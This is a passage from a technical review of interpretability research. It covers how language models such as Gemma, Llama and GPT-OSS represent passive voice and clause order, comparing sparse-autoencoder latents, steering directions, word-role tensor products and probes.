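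### Several latents in one layer

Ablation may work poorly because several latents represent the same phenomenon, so the others can compensate when one is set to 0. To test this, Jing and colleagues chose four latents for simile and four for politeness at layer 26. For each phenomenon, they changed one to four of its latents together, with 200 enhancement trials and 200 ablation trials. As a control, they changed the same number of random latents.

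Changing more latents helped little. Enhancement succeeded less often and ablation more often, but the same was true for the random control latents, so the gap between the chosen latents and the random ones hardly changed. This is probably because each additional change damages the text, and damaged text contains fewer noticeable similes or polite phrases whatever the latents represent.

Groups of latents may still control grammar. All four latents were in one layer, and other layers may carry the same information. When Hanna and Mueller changed several groups of latents together on garden-path sentences, Pythia's reading did switch. The phenomena here were also a figure of speech and a social convention, which may depend on more of the model than voice does.

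### Chinese and English

The two lists overlap more at some linguistic levels than others. Most of the Chinese entries for figures of speech and conversation, such as metaphor, hyperbole, politeness and turn-taking, have an English counterpart. Chinese morphology has fewer close matches because it includes reduplication, which repeats part of a word. In syntax, both lists include the passive, inversion, linking verbs and indirect speech, but only the Chinese list includes sentences made up of a topic and a comment about it.

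English and Chinese can share a phenomenon without sharing a latent for it. In the earlier version, Jing and colleagues saw many latents that fired in only one of the two languages. They wanted latents that worked in both, so they searched with equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences. They found some, but the results don't show how common such latents are, because the search favoured them.

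Chinese offers the same kind of control for the passive as Turkish and German, because it often puts the word "被" before the verb, as in "被吃" ("is eaten"). The Chinese list also has a separate entry for sentences whose subject is acted on. Some of these have no passive marker, such as "饭吃了" (literally "meal eaten"), which means that someone has eaten the meal. A latent that fired on these unmarked sentences as well as on marked passives in English and Chinese would seem to track a subject that is acted on, while one that fired only on the marked passives would be closer to the passive as a grammatical form.

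## SLAM: steering Gemma 2 with directions for voice and word order

LinguaLens tested whether single latents change what Llama writes, but its published tests did not cover voice. SLAM, which Harel-Canada and Sahai released in May 2026, watermarks text by steering Gemma 2 with directions for voice, phrase order and many other phenomena. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with a secret key recognize a model's text. Most watermarks make the model favour certain words, whereas SLAM is meant to make it favour certain grammatical forms.

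Harel-Canada and Sahai treat as fact that syntax occupies "specific, localized subspaces" of the residual stream, and cite Hewitt and Manning's tree probe as evidence. But that probe can miss both voice and clause order, so for these properties the claim depends on SLAM's own experiments.

### From sentence pairs to latents

The study uses 46,579 sentence pairs for 104 phenomena, 90 of them from LinguaLens. For the other 14, including voice and clefts, Harel-Canada and Sahai had the language model Qwen3.5-9B write pairs of sentences with the same meaning but different structures. They used a semantic parser, a program that turns a sentence into a representation of its meaning, to check that the meanings matched. This check should reject a pair like "The fish is eaten" and "The fish eats", which LinguaLens's example edit would produce.

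The pairs cover finance, biology, sports, fiction and news, so that a latent for one topic won't be mistaken for a latent for a structure. The reported total exceeds 20,800, the most that an appendix's cap of 200 pairs per phenomenon would allow. Perhaps the cap applied to each subject area separately.

The researchers encoded every token with a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents, then averaged each latent's values over the sentence. The order matters. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1.5 and scores 2 on one token and 0 on another. Encoding first gives values of 2 and 0, which average 1. Averaging the activations first gives a single score of 1, which is below the threshold, so the latent's value would be 0.

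Averaging over tokens affects voice and word order differently. "In the morning she slept" and "She slept in the morning" contain the same words. Latents that detect single words have nearly the same average in both, unless they respond to capital letters, so a latent that separates the pair probably depends on context. In an active-passive pair, only the passive sentence contains "was" and "by", so latents that detect these words can also separate the pair.

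Sentence length can also create a false contrast. A latent with the value 4 on every full stop and 0 elsewhere would average 4/6 = 0.67 in "The dog chased the cat" and 4/8 = 0.50 in "The cat was chased by the dog", counting the full stops. Harel-Canada and Sahai compared the pairs in both directions, so this latent would look like a latent for active voice in every subject area, unless a later filter removed it.

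They ranked the latents with

score = |contrast| × purity × consistency

Contrast is the average difference between the two sentences of a pair. Purity is the share of pairs in which the latent is higher on the sentence with the target structure. Consistency is the size of the contrast divided by its standard deviation across the five subject areas. Here are two made-up latents with the same average contrast:

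| Contrast in each subject area | Average | Purity | Consistency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| 2.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The second latent responds only in one subject area, so its score is far lower. But the formula does little to distinguish a latent for a category from a latent for one of its markers. The word "was" is as useful for spotting passives about banks as passives about football, so a latent for "was" could score well on all three parts. Harel-Canada and Sahai also write that they measured purity on ordinary web text, but they don't explain how they found pairs there.

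On the 2B model, the search started with a total of 51,078 candidates across 13 layers and 104 phenomena. A first filter kept the 4,922 with a positive "causal gap", a term the paper does not define, on at least 80% of test prompts. Requiring a score above 0.05 left 2,104, about 4% of the original total. On the 9B model, the same filters cut 50,819 candidates to 1,057.

Directions survived for 46 of the 104 phenomena on the 2B model and 60 on the 9B model. The text gives only these totals, so voice or any of the word-order phenomena could be missing. With the same dictionaries, directions survived for more phenomena on the instruction-tuned models, 73 to 75 on the 2B and about 76 on the 9B. A phenomenon missing from the base model's set may therefore still have a direction in the base model.

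### From latents to directions

For each phenomenon, Harel-Canada and Sahai built a table of latent differences, with a row for each sentence pair and a column for each latent. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the table. SVD finds the pattern across latents that best accounts for all the rows, then the best pattern at right angles to the first, and so on.

Suppose there are three latents. The first fires on passive participles, the second on "by" and the third on active verbs. Two passive–active pairs give the rows (2, 1, −1) and (4, 2, −2). Both are multiples of (2, 1, −1), so SVD needs only that one pattern. SLAM turns it into a direction in three steps:

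1. Set negative entries to zero, which gives (2, 1, 0).
2. Add two units of the first latent's decoder direction to one unit of the second's.
3. Divide the result by its length.

If the decoder directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the second step gives (2, 1, 0) again. Dividing by its length, √5, gives the final direction, (0.89, 0.45, 0).

Harel-Canada and Sahai justify the first step by arguing that adding a vector can't reproduce a drop in a latent, because latents can't have negative values. But steering can also subtract a decoder direction, which would lower the third latent if it was above zero. The direction in the example strengthens the passive-voice latents but leaves the active-voice one unchanged.

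This step also makes it hard to tell whether Gemma has one direction for voice or two. Reversing the pairs gives (−2, −1, 1), which becomes (0, 0, 1) when the negative entries are set to zero. The passive and active directions are then at right angles, whereas a plain difference in means would make them exact opposites.

The ten directions that SLAM uses for a phenomenon may also overlap. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but setting the negative entry to zero turns the second into (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the first. Later patterns can also reflect differences among the pairs, such as whether a passive has a "by" phrase. So even if steering works best with ten directions, voice need not take up ten independent dimensions.

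### One direction or ten

While Gemma writes, SLAM adds the chosen directions to the residual stream at every new token. To detect the watermark, the researchers run the finished text through the model and measure how far its activations extend along the same directions. They set the threshold so that about 2.3% of ordinary texts would exceed it.

The table shows the number of watermarked texts detected out of 100. The result for each number of directions is from the steering strength that gave the best text quality while keeping detection at 90% or higher.

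| Directions per phenomenon | 2B model: detected (strength) | 9B model: detected (strength) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% (12) | 90% (15) |
| 5 | 100% (3) | 100% (10) |
| 10 | 100% (3) | 100% (12) |
| 15 | 100% (5) | 91% (8) |

On the 9B model, a single direction never got above 90%, even at a strength of 20. Five directions reached 100%, but ten damaged the text less. Harel-Canada and Sahai conclude that the larger model spreads a structural concept over 5 to 15 latents, each of which separates the pairs only weakly, but they report no direct measurement to support that range.

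Even if the paper's claim about the latents is right, the concept could still have a single direction. In the three-latent example, SVD combined two latents into one direction. The main text describes the one-direction setting as steering with individual latents, but the appendix suggests that it used the first SVD pattern. The 90% ceiling is evidence against a single latent capturing the concept if the setting used individual latents, or against control along one direction if it used the SVD pattern.

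The spread could also come from the dictionary. Both models' dictionaries had about 16,000 latents, although the 9B model is much larger. For six layers of the 9B model, Harel-Canada and Sahai also replaced the default dictionaries with sparser ones because the defaults had an L0 above 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that when L0 is too low, latents mix features that often occur together. If one latent were enough in the 131,000-latent dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues trained for the 9B model, the spread would come from the smaller dictionary.

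Adding directions can also make the watermark easier to detect without giving better control of the grammar. For a text of T tokens, each direction gets a score

z = (average projection − usual average) / (usual standard deviation / √T)

where "usual" refers to unwatermarked text. SLAM adds the scores, divides by the square root of their number and adjusts the result so that ordinary text averages zero. Suppose the usual average is 5, the standard deviation is 4 and the text has 100 tokens. An average projection of 5.4 then gives z = 0.4/0.4 = 1, well below the threshold of 2. If ten independent directions each score 1, the total is 10/√10 = 3.2, which is above it. Ten weak effects can therefore pass where one fails, even if no direction works better than before.

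The total strength of the steering may also differ. Harel-Canada and Sahai describe summing the directions for a layer, but elsewhere refer to a combined vector scaled to a fixed length. Ten unit vectors at right angles to each other add up to a vector about 3.2 times as long as one of them, so without that scaling, ten directions at strength 12 would push the model harder than one at strength 20.

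Replacing the chosen directions with random ones cut detection to 16% on the 2B model and 1% on the 9B model, so the choice of direction matters. Part of the 16% may be due to selection, because SLAM writes up to four versions of a text and keeps the first that passes the test. Without steering, each version has a 2.3% chance of passing, so at least one of four would pass for 1 − 0.977⁴ = 9% of prompts. Selection can't explain the main result, because watermarked texts scored about 15 on the 2B model and 12 on the 9B model.

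Random directions are a weak control for grammar, and latents for topics would be a better one. Steering Gemma along a direction for football would probably make it write about football, so the finished text would score higher along that direction. SLAM could then detect the steering even if the syntax hadn't changed.

### No count of passives

Neither the paper nor its appendices report how many passives or fronted phrases Gemma wrote with and without steering. The other measures cover text quality, grammatical errors, variety of wording and similarity of meaning. Klerings and colleagues, by contrast, checked the tense and aspect of their steered models' sentences. SLAM's results show that its directions change Gemma's text consistently, but not that they make Gemma use the passive.

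The experiments also don't isolate voice. Even with one direction per phenomenon, SLAM steers with seven features at once, often in different layers. In the standard setup, the secret key determines which seven of the ten highest-scoring features are used. At most ten phenomena can therefore contribute to the watermark, and voice might not be one of them.

Some evidence suggests that the directions mix syntax with other features of a text. Watermarked texts were about three-quarters as long as ordinary ones. When Harel-Canada and Sahai used the base models' dictionaries to steer the instruction-tuned models, text quality fell by about 4 points on their scale, compared with 1 to 2 points for the base models. They suspect that the directions push the tuned models towards the base models' style of prose. Voice is partly a matter of style, so this doesn't rule out a voice direction.

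For clause order there is even less evidence. The abstract gives "clause order" as an example of what the directions encode, but no item on the list of 104 phenomena has that name. The closest items change the order of words or phrases:

| Phenomenon | Example | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| PP-fronting | "She slept in the morning" → "In the morning she slept" | Capital letters, sometimes a comma |
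| Locative inversion | "A dog came into the room" → "Into the room came a dog" | Capital letters |
| Extraposition | "That he left is clear" → "It is clear that he left" | Adds "it" |
| Cleft | "The dog chased the cat" → "It was the dog that chased the cat" | Adds "it was" and "that" |

PP-fronting, which moves a prepositional phrase to the front, is closest to the contrast between "She slept when he left" and "When he left, she slept". But unlike "when he left", a phrase such as "in the morning" has no verb of its own. A direction for fronted phrases might also work for fronted clauses. One could test this by measuring the position of "when" sentences along that direction.

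### What editing the text shows

Word edits left the watermark detectable in every text, but a paraphrasing model called DIPPER cut the detection rate to 12% on the 2B model and 10% on the 9B model. Harel-Canada and Sahai say this is because the watermark is in the syntax, which DIPPER restructures. If so, DIPPER should have removed many of the constructions that steering added, but Harel-Canada and Sahai did not count those constructions before or after paraphrasing.

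The word edits can't distinguish the passive from its marker words, such as "was" and "by". One edit replaced only words of at least four letters, so it left both in place. Another deleted each word with a probability of 30%, so the phrase "was chased by" would stay intact about 34% of the time (0.7³). A third of the 2B model's average score of 15 is 5, still well above the threshold, so the watermark could survive even if it consisted entirely of such phrases.

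DIPPER's effect is also ambiguous, because it changes vocabulary as well as structure. The researchers set its reordering control to zero and its word-change control to 60, so the lost signal could have been at least partly in the words.

A different rewriting attack left detection at 100%. It tried 50 times to replace six words at a time, in texts of at most 200 tokens. The attack rejected changes that lowered the quality too much, and Harel-Canada and Sahai do not report how many it accepted. If most attempts succeeded, few of the original constructions remained, and the watermark must be in something that the rewriting preserved, such as style.

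### Early or middle layers

Syntactic alternations tend to score highest at layers 13 and 14 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, and between layers 9 and 22 of the 9B model's 42. Prefixes and suffixes peak earlier, by layer 7 or 8. LinguaLens instead places passive voice in layers 0 to 2 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, which is the first tenth of the model rather than roughly the middle.

The choice of layers may explain some of this. Harel-Canada and Sahai searched only layers 2 to 14 of the 2B model and 2 to 22 of the 9B model. The 2B peak is at the edge of its search range, so the true peak could be deeper. The reported peaks also describe a group of 21 phenomena, only one of which is voice.

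A likelier explanation is that the studies answer different questions. Jing and colleagues asked which phenomena stand out most in each group of layers, while Harel-Canada and Sahai asked in which layer each phenomenon scores highest. Suppose the scores were as follows:

| Layer | Passive | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 13 | 3 | 9 |

The passive is clearly distinct from metaphor at layer 1, but its own score is highest at layer 13, so both studies could be right about the same model.

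SLAM's score may also favour deeper layers because activations tend to grow with depth. Lieberum and colleagues found that the typical length of activation vectors varies by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. They evened out these differences while training Gemma Scope, then rescaled the released dictionaries to work on the original activations. If every latent value in a layer doubles, the contrast doubles while purity and consistency stay the same, so the score doubles too.

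In the LinguaLens data, the average maximum activation of English syntax latents also rises with depth, from 0.12 at layer 0 to 0.68 at layer 15 and 2.59 at layer 30. Choosing the layer with the highest activation would therefore have located syntax near the end of Llama. This growth can't fully explain SLAM's late peaks, because prefixes and suffixes peaked early on the same score.

The studies may also have found different latents. An early latent could respond to "was" followed by a participle, and a later one to a subject that is acted on. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) uses active–passive pairs to measure changes in attention in 12 models, including Gemma 2 2B. Its main measure averages over layers 2 to 5, on the assumption that syntactic processing concentrates there, so it can't show whether voice matters more in those layers than in later ones.

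Probing results for syntax as a whole agree better with SLAM. Of the studies Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 56 report where probes worked best, most often in the middle layers, though the reviewers note that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" differently. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also found that tree probes typically work best in the middle layers. But it found little relation between how well probes could recover syntax trees from a model and how well the model did on grammar tests, so the best layer for probing isn't necessarily the best layer for steering.

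No one appears to have published a replication of SLAM or a reply to it. Harel-Canada and Sahai plan to release their code and directions and to extend the method to Qwen models. Other researchers could then steer with voice alone, one layer at a time, including layers 0 and 1, and count the passives that Gemma writes.

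## Who did what to whom: words stored with their roles

Steering with fixed vectors, as SLAM does, assumes that making a sentence passive changes the activation in the same way regardless of the nouns. A model might instead store each word together with its role, such as "dog" as the subject. Voice would then follow from which noun has which role, and the activation wouldn't need to represent "passive" itself.

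### Multiplying words by roles

If a model simply added up the vectors for "dog", "chased" and "cat", then "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" would get the same total. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, test a solution that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1987, the tensor product representation. It gives each word a vector and each role a vector, and multiplies every coordinate of the word by every coordinate of its role. This produces a table of numbers for each word, and the sentence is the sum of the tables:

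sentence = Σ word ⊗ role

Let "dog" be (1, 0) and "cat" (0, 1), and let the grammatical positions be subject (1, 0, 0), object (0, 1, 0) and "by" phrase (0, 0, 1). Leaving out everything but the nouns, the sums are

| Sentence | Noun | Subject | Object | "By" phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat | dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | cat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The cat was chased by the dog | dog | 0 | 0 | 1 |
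| | cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying a table by the subject vector gives the table's subject column. That column is (1, 0), or "dog", in the active sentence and (0, 1), or "cat", in the passive. In a real model, another linear map would mix these six numbers across thousands of coordinates, but the same kind of readout would still work.

The roles could also be agent (the doer) and patient (the one acted on). Both sentences then have the same sum:

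dog ⊗ agent + cat ⊗ patient

*Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) requires the word-role pairs to identify each structure uniquely. Agent and patient pairs identify the event but not whether the sentence is active or passive, so a model that stored only the sum of these pairs would lose the voice. It would have to store voice separately, perhaps as a direction.

### A voice direction that nothing stores

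Grammatical positions can produce a voice direction by themselves. In the example, going from active to passive adds "cat" and removes "dog" in the subject column. For the reverse event ("The cat chased the dog" and "The dog was chased by the cat"), the subject column changes in the opposite way. Averaging the two differences cancels these changes and leaves

| | Subject | Object | "By" phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
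| dog | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| cat | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

This direction has length 1. Both active sentences project to −0.5 on it and both passives to 0.5, so a linear probe would separate them perfectly. But the projection only measures whether a noun is in a "by" phrase or an object position. "The cat was chased" and "The cat slept" have neither, so both project to 0.

Steering "The dog chased the cat" by adding this direction moves its projection from −0.5 to 0.5, but the subject column still contains "dog". No fixed vector can put the right noun there for every sentence, because the right noun varies. If a model stores sentences this way, steering might produce "was" and "by" but still get the event wrong.

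### Subjects in BERT and GPT-2

Early evidence on roles came from probes. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network for each of 24 languages to separate subjects from objects in multilingual BERT. In layers 7 to 10, these probes were over 90% accurate for most languages. At layer 10, probes trained on one language averaged 83% accuracy on the others.

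The team left passive subjects out of the training data and then ran the classifiers on them. The average result fell between subject and object, even in layers that separated ordinary subjects and objects well. This would be expected if BERT combined grammatical position with who did what, since the cat in "The cat was chased" is a subject but is acted on like an object. The same average could also arise if the classifiers confidently labeled some of these nouns subjects and others objects. Being animate raised a noun's probability of being classified as a subject by about 16%, so passive subjects may look less like subjects partly because many of them are inanimate.

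The follow-up, *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022), focused on vocabulary. A probe can guess the roles in "The chef chopped the onion" from the nouns alone, so the researchers swapped subjects and objects to make sentences like "The onion chopped the chef", and tested probes on English BERT and GPT-2. Early layers mostly reflected what each noun usually does, while later layers reflected its role in the sentence. When the researchers scrambled the words by up to two places, probes did little better than chance on nouns in unusual roles, so a noun's rough position was not enough to identify its role.

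In GPT-2 and newer decoder-only models, a probe on "cat" in "The cat was chased" can't identify it as a passive subject, because the verb comes later.

### Sentences stored at the full stop

McCoy and colleagues therefore looked at the full stop, the first token at which the whole sentence is available. They used seven decoder-only models, including Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. Some of their sentences had two clauses or a passive verb. For each model, they trained a second network to reproduce a sentence word for word from the activation at its full stop. They then fitted sums of word-role products to the activations and gave the second network these sums in place of the activations.

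Roles based on each word's position, counted from both ends of the sentence, worked much better than roles based on grammatical position, but the test favours word order because the network had to put every word in the right place. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network reproduced 71% of sentences from the real activations and 96% from the sums. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the activations contain a noisy version of a structure that the sums contain exactly.

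Numbered positions would also encode clause order without a direction for it. In "When he left, she slept", "when" is the first word, and in "She slept when he left" it is the third. The difference between the two sums includes

when ⊗ (first − third)

along with changes for the other four words. A probe could find the part that involves "when", but with longer clauses the word would move by a different amount, and with "because" the word vector would change.

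The second network was new, so this experiment doesn't show that the language models use the structure. To test that, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks, including turning active sentences into passives, which it did correctly 94% of the time. They then replaced its activations for the input sentence, at every token and layer, with sums of products. The best roles were specific to the task, and each combined the grammatical position of an earlier word with that of the current one. With these replacements, GPT-OSS stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on all six tasks.

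Editing the products also changed what GPT-OSS wrote. When the model had to put a sentence into the present tense, edits that moved an adjective such as "polite" from the object to the subject worked 98% of the time. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks was 90%. Changing which word was present usually required editing only that word's token, but changing its role required edits at many tokens. For passives and tense, edits that followed sentence structure succeeded much more often than edits that followed only word order.

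This is the best evidence that a recent decoder uses roles to produce passives. But the inputs were all in the active voice, and the researchers did not alter the instruction to "passivize". GPT-OSS could represent that instruction as a single direction and still use roles to place each noun.

A model could also have a separate, unrelated vector for every word-role pair, such as "dog as subject" and "dog as object". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the sums. If the pairs were unrelated, a sentence with three unseen pairs would leave three words to guess, with a 1 in 6 chance of getting them all right. The fitted sums did much better than guessing on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, so the model must reuse roles across words.

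The results are less specific about how words and roles combine. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), an early use of this fitting method, also tried multiplying the word and role vectors coordinate by coordinate. That worked about as well as the tensor product once the vectors had 60 dimensions instead of 20.

### From products to latents

If a model stores words this way, a sparse autoencoder should find latents for word-role pairs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* derives such latents directly. To score "dog as subject", undo the linear map to recover the table, take the subject column, and multiply it by the vector for "dog":

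score = dog · (table × subject)

In the example, this gives 1 for "The dog chased the cat" and 0 for "The cat was chased by the dog". Each step is linear apart from a constant offset, so the steps combine into one set of encoder weights and one offset, the same form a latent has before the sparsity rule is applied.

The researchers tested this on 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. They took activations from the last layer of three language models, at the full stop, and also used three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They fitted a sum of products to each model and derived 159 latents from it, one for each of 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs. For comparison, they trained TopK dictionaries in the usual way and supervised dictionaries with an extra loss that tied each latent to one pair.

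In each dictionary's cells, the first number is the share of variance the dictionary reconstructs. The second is latent quality, the probability that a latent is more active on a sentence with its pair than on one without it, so 50% is chance.

| Model | Variance explained by products | TopK | Supervised | Derived from products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 0.94 | 0.98 / 72.5% | 0.97 / 100.0% | 0.93 / 99.8% |
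| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 0.99 / 92.6% | 0.99 / 97.3% | 0.97 / 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 0.98 / 80.8% | 0.96 / 99.4% | 0.92 / 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.97 / 94.1% | 1.00 / 99.8% | 0.99 / 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.98 / 94.0% | 0.99 / 99.9% | 0.98 / 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.74 | 0.99 / 97.9% | 0.99 / 99.5% | 0.98 / 99.9% |

The derived latents track their pairs about as well as the supervised ones, and usually better than the TopK latents. The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence about roles, because the latents can take any positive value and any number of them can fire at once, so they can reconstruct variation that the products don't account for. In the language models, the products explain only 64–74% of the variance, but the dictionaries derived from them reconstruct at least 98%.

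The TopK scores also don't show whether every pair has a latent that tracks it. The researchers matched each TopK latent to the pair it tracked best, then averaged over latents, so the average could be high even if several latents shared one pair and another pair had none.

All these sentences are active and have the same word order, so the subject is always both the agent and the first noun. "Subject-actor" could equally be "agent-actor" or "actor as first noun", and distinguishing them would require passive sentences.

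The paper's patching experiment uses a passive. After "the linguist will see the student", the model has to complete "the student will be seen by the". Replacing "linguist" with "actor" in the first sentence changes the answer, and adding the difference predicted by the products had almost exactly the same effect as ordinary patching (correlations of 0.9998 or higher). But the model could find the answer by choosing the noun that has appeared only once, without identifying who saw whom.

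If latents stand for word-role pairs, the searches that LinguaLens and SLAM ran would also miss voice. With 77 equally common nouns, a latent for "dog in a 'by' phrase" would fire on about 1.3% of full passives. By the LinguaLens formula, it would score about 0.03 even if it never fired on an active sentence. The high scores that LinguaLens reports for syntax must therefore come from broader latents, though a latent that detects "was" would be broad enough.

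### Dictionaries that use neighbouring tokens

A standard sparse autoencoder processes each token's activation separately, while roles and clause order depend on relations between tokens. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training so that a fifth of the latents stay steady from one token to the next. The extra loss compares the pattern of these latents on a token with the pattern on the previous token and with patterns from other texts. With one other text, a similarity of 0.9 to the previous token and 0.1 to the other text gives a loss of

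−ln [e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + e^0.1)] = 0.37

If the first similarity drops to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.51.

The researchers expected the steady latents to capture meaning and the rest to capture syntax. In Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, the steady latents did group tokens by topic, and the others grouped them by part of speech. When they compared each token with a random earlier token instead of its neighbour, accuracy on syntax fell by 0.10.

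"Syntax" here means only part of speech, which can change with every word. Clause order lasts longer, because once a model has read "When he left,", it stays true until the end of the sentence that a subordinate clause came first. A latent for clause order would be steadier than one for nouns but would have to reset at each full stop, so it fits neither group well.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) instead splits each activation of Gemma 2 2B into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. An attention step computes the predictable part from earlier activations, and a sparse autoencoder encodes the rest. The paper tests this method on garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Grouping tokens by similarity in the predictable part gave the correct structure, while grouping them using standard dictionaries treated "the old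 man" as a phrase.

This result needs careful interpretation because nothing up to "man" shows that it is a verb. Any sign of the correct structure has to come from "the boat". Lubana and colleagues also compared similarities between phrases, not individual latents, and these comparisons don't show whether Gemma uses the structure.

In "When he left, she slept", the clause order is already clear from the tokens before "slept", so at "slept" it would probably end up in the predictable part. Because the sparsity penalty applies only to the new part, clause order could be easy to read from the predictable part but spread over many latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the value of such designs depends on whether their units capture the distinction being studied. Neither paper tests voice or clause order.

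### Telling roles from a voice direction

A voice probe can succeed under either account, because grammatical positions alone are enough to make it work. Reversing the event is more informative. In the toy example, the active–passive difference for a dog chasing a cat and the difference for a cat chasing a dog have a cosine similarity of −0.5. If the passive only added a fixed vector, the similarity would be 1. Real noun vectors are similar to each other, which would raise the −0.5, so researchers would also need pairs with unrelated nouns for comparison.

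Both accounts could be true. If the model stores grammatical positions and also adds a voice vector of length 2 at right angles to them, the similarity becomes

(−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25

One could look for that extra vector by fitting the word-role products, subtracting them, and testing whether a probe can still separate "The cat was chased" from "The cat was tired". If it can, and steering along the probe's direction makes the model write passives with the right participants, voice has its own direction. If the probe fails, but moving "cat" from object to subject and "dog" into a "by" phrase makes the model treat the sentence as passive, roles are the better explanation. That edit should also work for nouns not used to fit the products.

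Whether voice has its own direction may also depend on whether the model is reading or writing. After reading a passive sentence, a model can work out the voice from the roles of the nouns, but when it is asked to write one on any topic, it has no nouns yet and must represent the request in some other way. Nobody appears to have compared the two cases.

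## Latents compared with simpler directions and random controls

A difference in means takes minutes to calculate from a set of active–passive sentence pairs. Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more computing power, and someone still has to find the right latent. Latents are therefore worth the effort only if they predict a property better, steer the model better, or reveal something that labelled sentences would not. Researchers have tested for these advantages mostly on topics and other properties that have little to do with grammar.

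### Predicting with latents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They computed Gemma Scope latents for Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. They then trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained five standard classifiers on the raw activations. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

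In practice, a researcher would try several classifiers and keep the one that does best on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues followed this procedure with and without latent probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, a latent probe came first on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including latent probes slightly lowered the average test score. The average can fall because the probe that does best on validation data may do worse than another probe on new data. Latents gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some labels were wrong.

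One of the datasets, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A single latent that fires on ungrammatical text reached an AUC of 0.76. Some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the labels, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than a probe on raw activations did. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences. The raw probe had also exposed the label errors. CoLA doesn't test voice, since a sentence can be grammatical in either voice.

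Two of the other results are reasons for caution when looking for a passive latent. A latent for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation scored 0.82 at separating AI-written from human text, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. A latent for "was" could separate passives from actives in the same way.

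Reading only the last token may put latents at a disadvantage, because a property can show up earlier in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's maximum over all tokens, the latent probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baseline access to all tokens too, with a probe of the form

score = Σ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ are a softmax of xₜ · q

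Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The direction q determines how much weight each token gets, and v is used to detect the property in the weighted tokens. For voice, q could give the participle the most weight. With this baseline, and with both pooled and last-token probes available to each side, the latents' win rate fell to 8.7%.

### Steering with latents and with plain directions

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared latents with other ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of four sites, two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents and did not choose them for grammar. A language model wrote training texts for each concept, and another model gave each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score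 is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
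| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference in means beat latents at both detection and steering. Choosing a latent with labelled examples instead of its Neuronpedia label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the label often led to a poor choice when the dictionary had a better latent. Searching the labels for "passive voice" could lead to the same mistake. However, the latents chosen with examples steered no better, and the linear probe steered even worse, although it was among the best at detecting concepts. Word counts alone scored 0.914 on detection, so most of these concepts are easy to recognize from vocabulary.

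Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar gap in controlling which language Llama 3.1 8B writes in. A difference in means scored 84.5 when calculated from raw activations and 42.3 when calculated from latents. The two calculations used different layers, in part because dictionaries existed only for some layers, so the latents may not account for the whole gap.

### Choosing latents by their effects

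Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench's results were poor partly because it steered with the wrong latents. They give Gemma a neutral prompt, turn a latent up, and check the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most promotes. The latent's output score is the increase in

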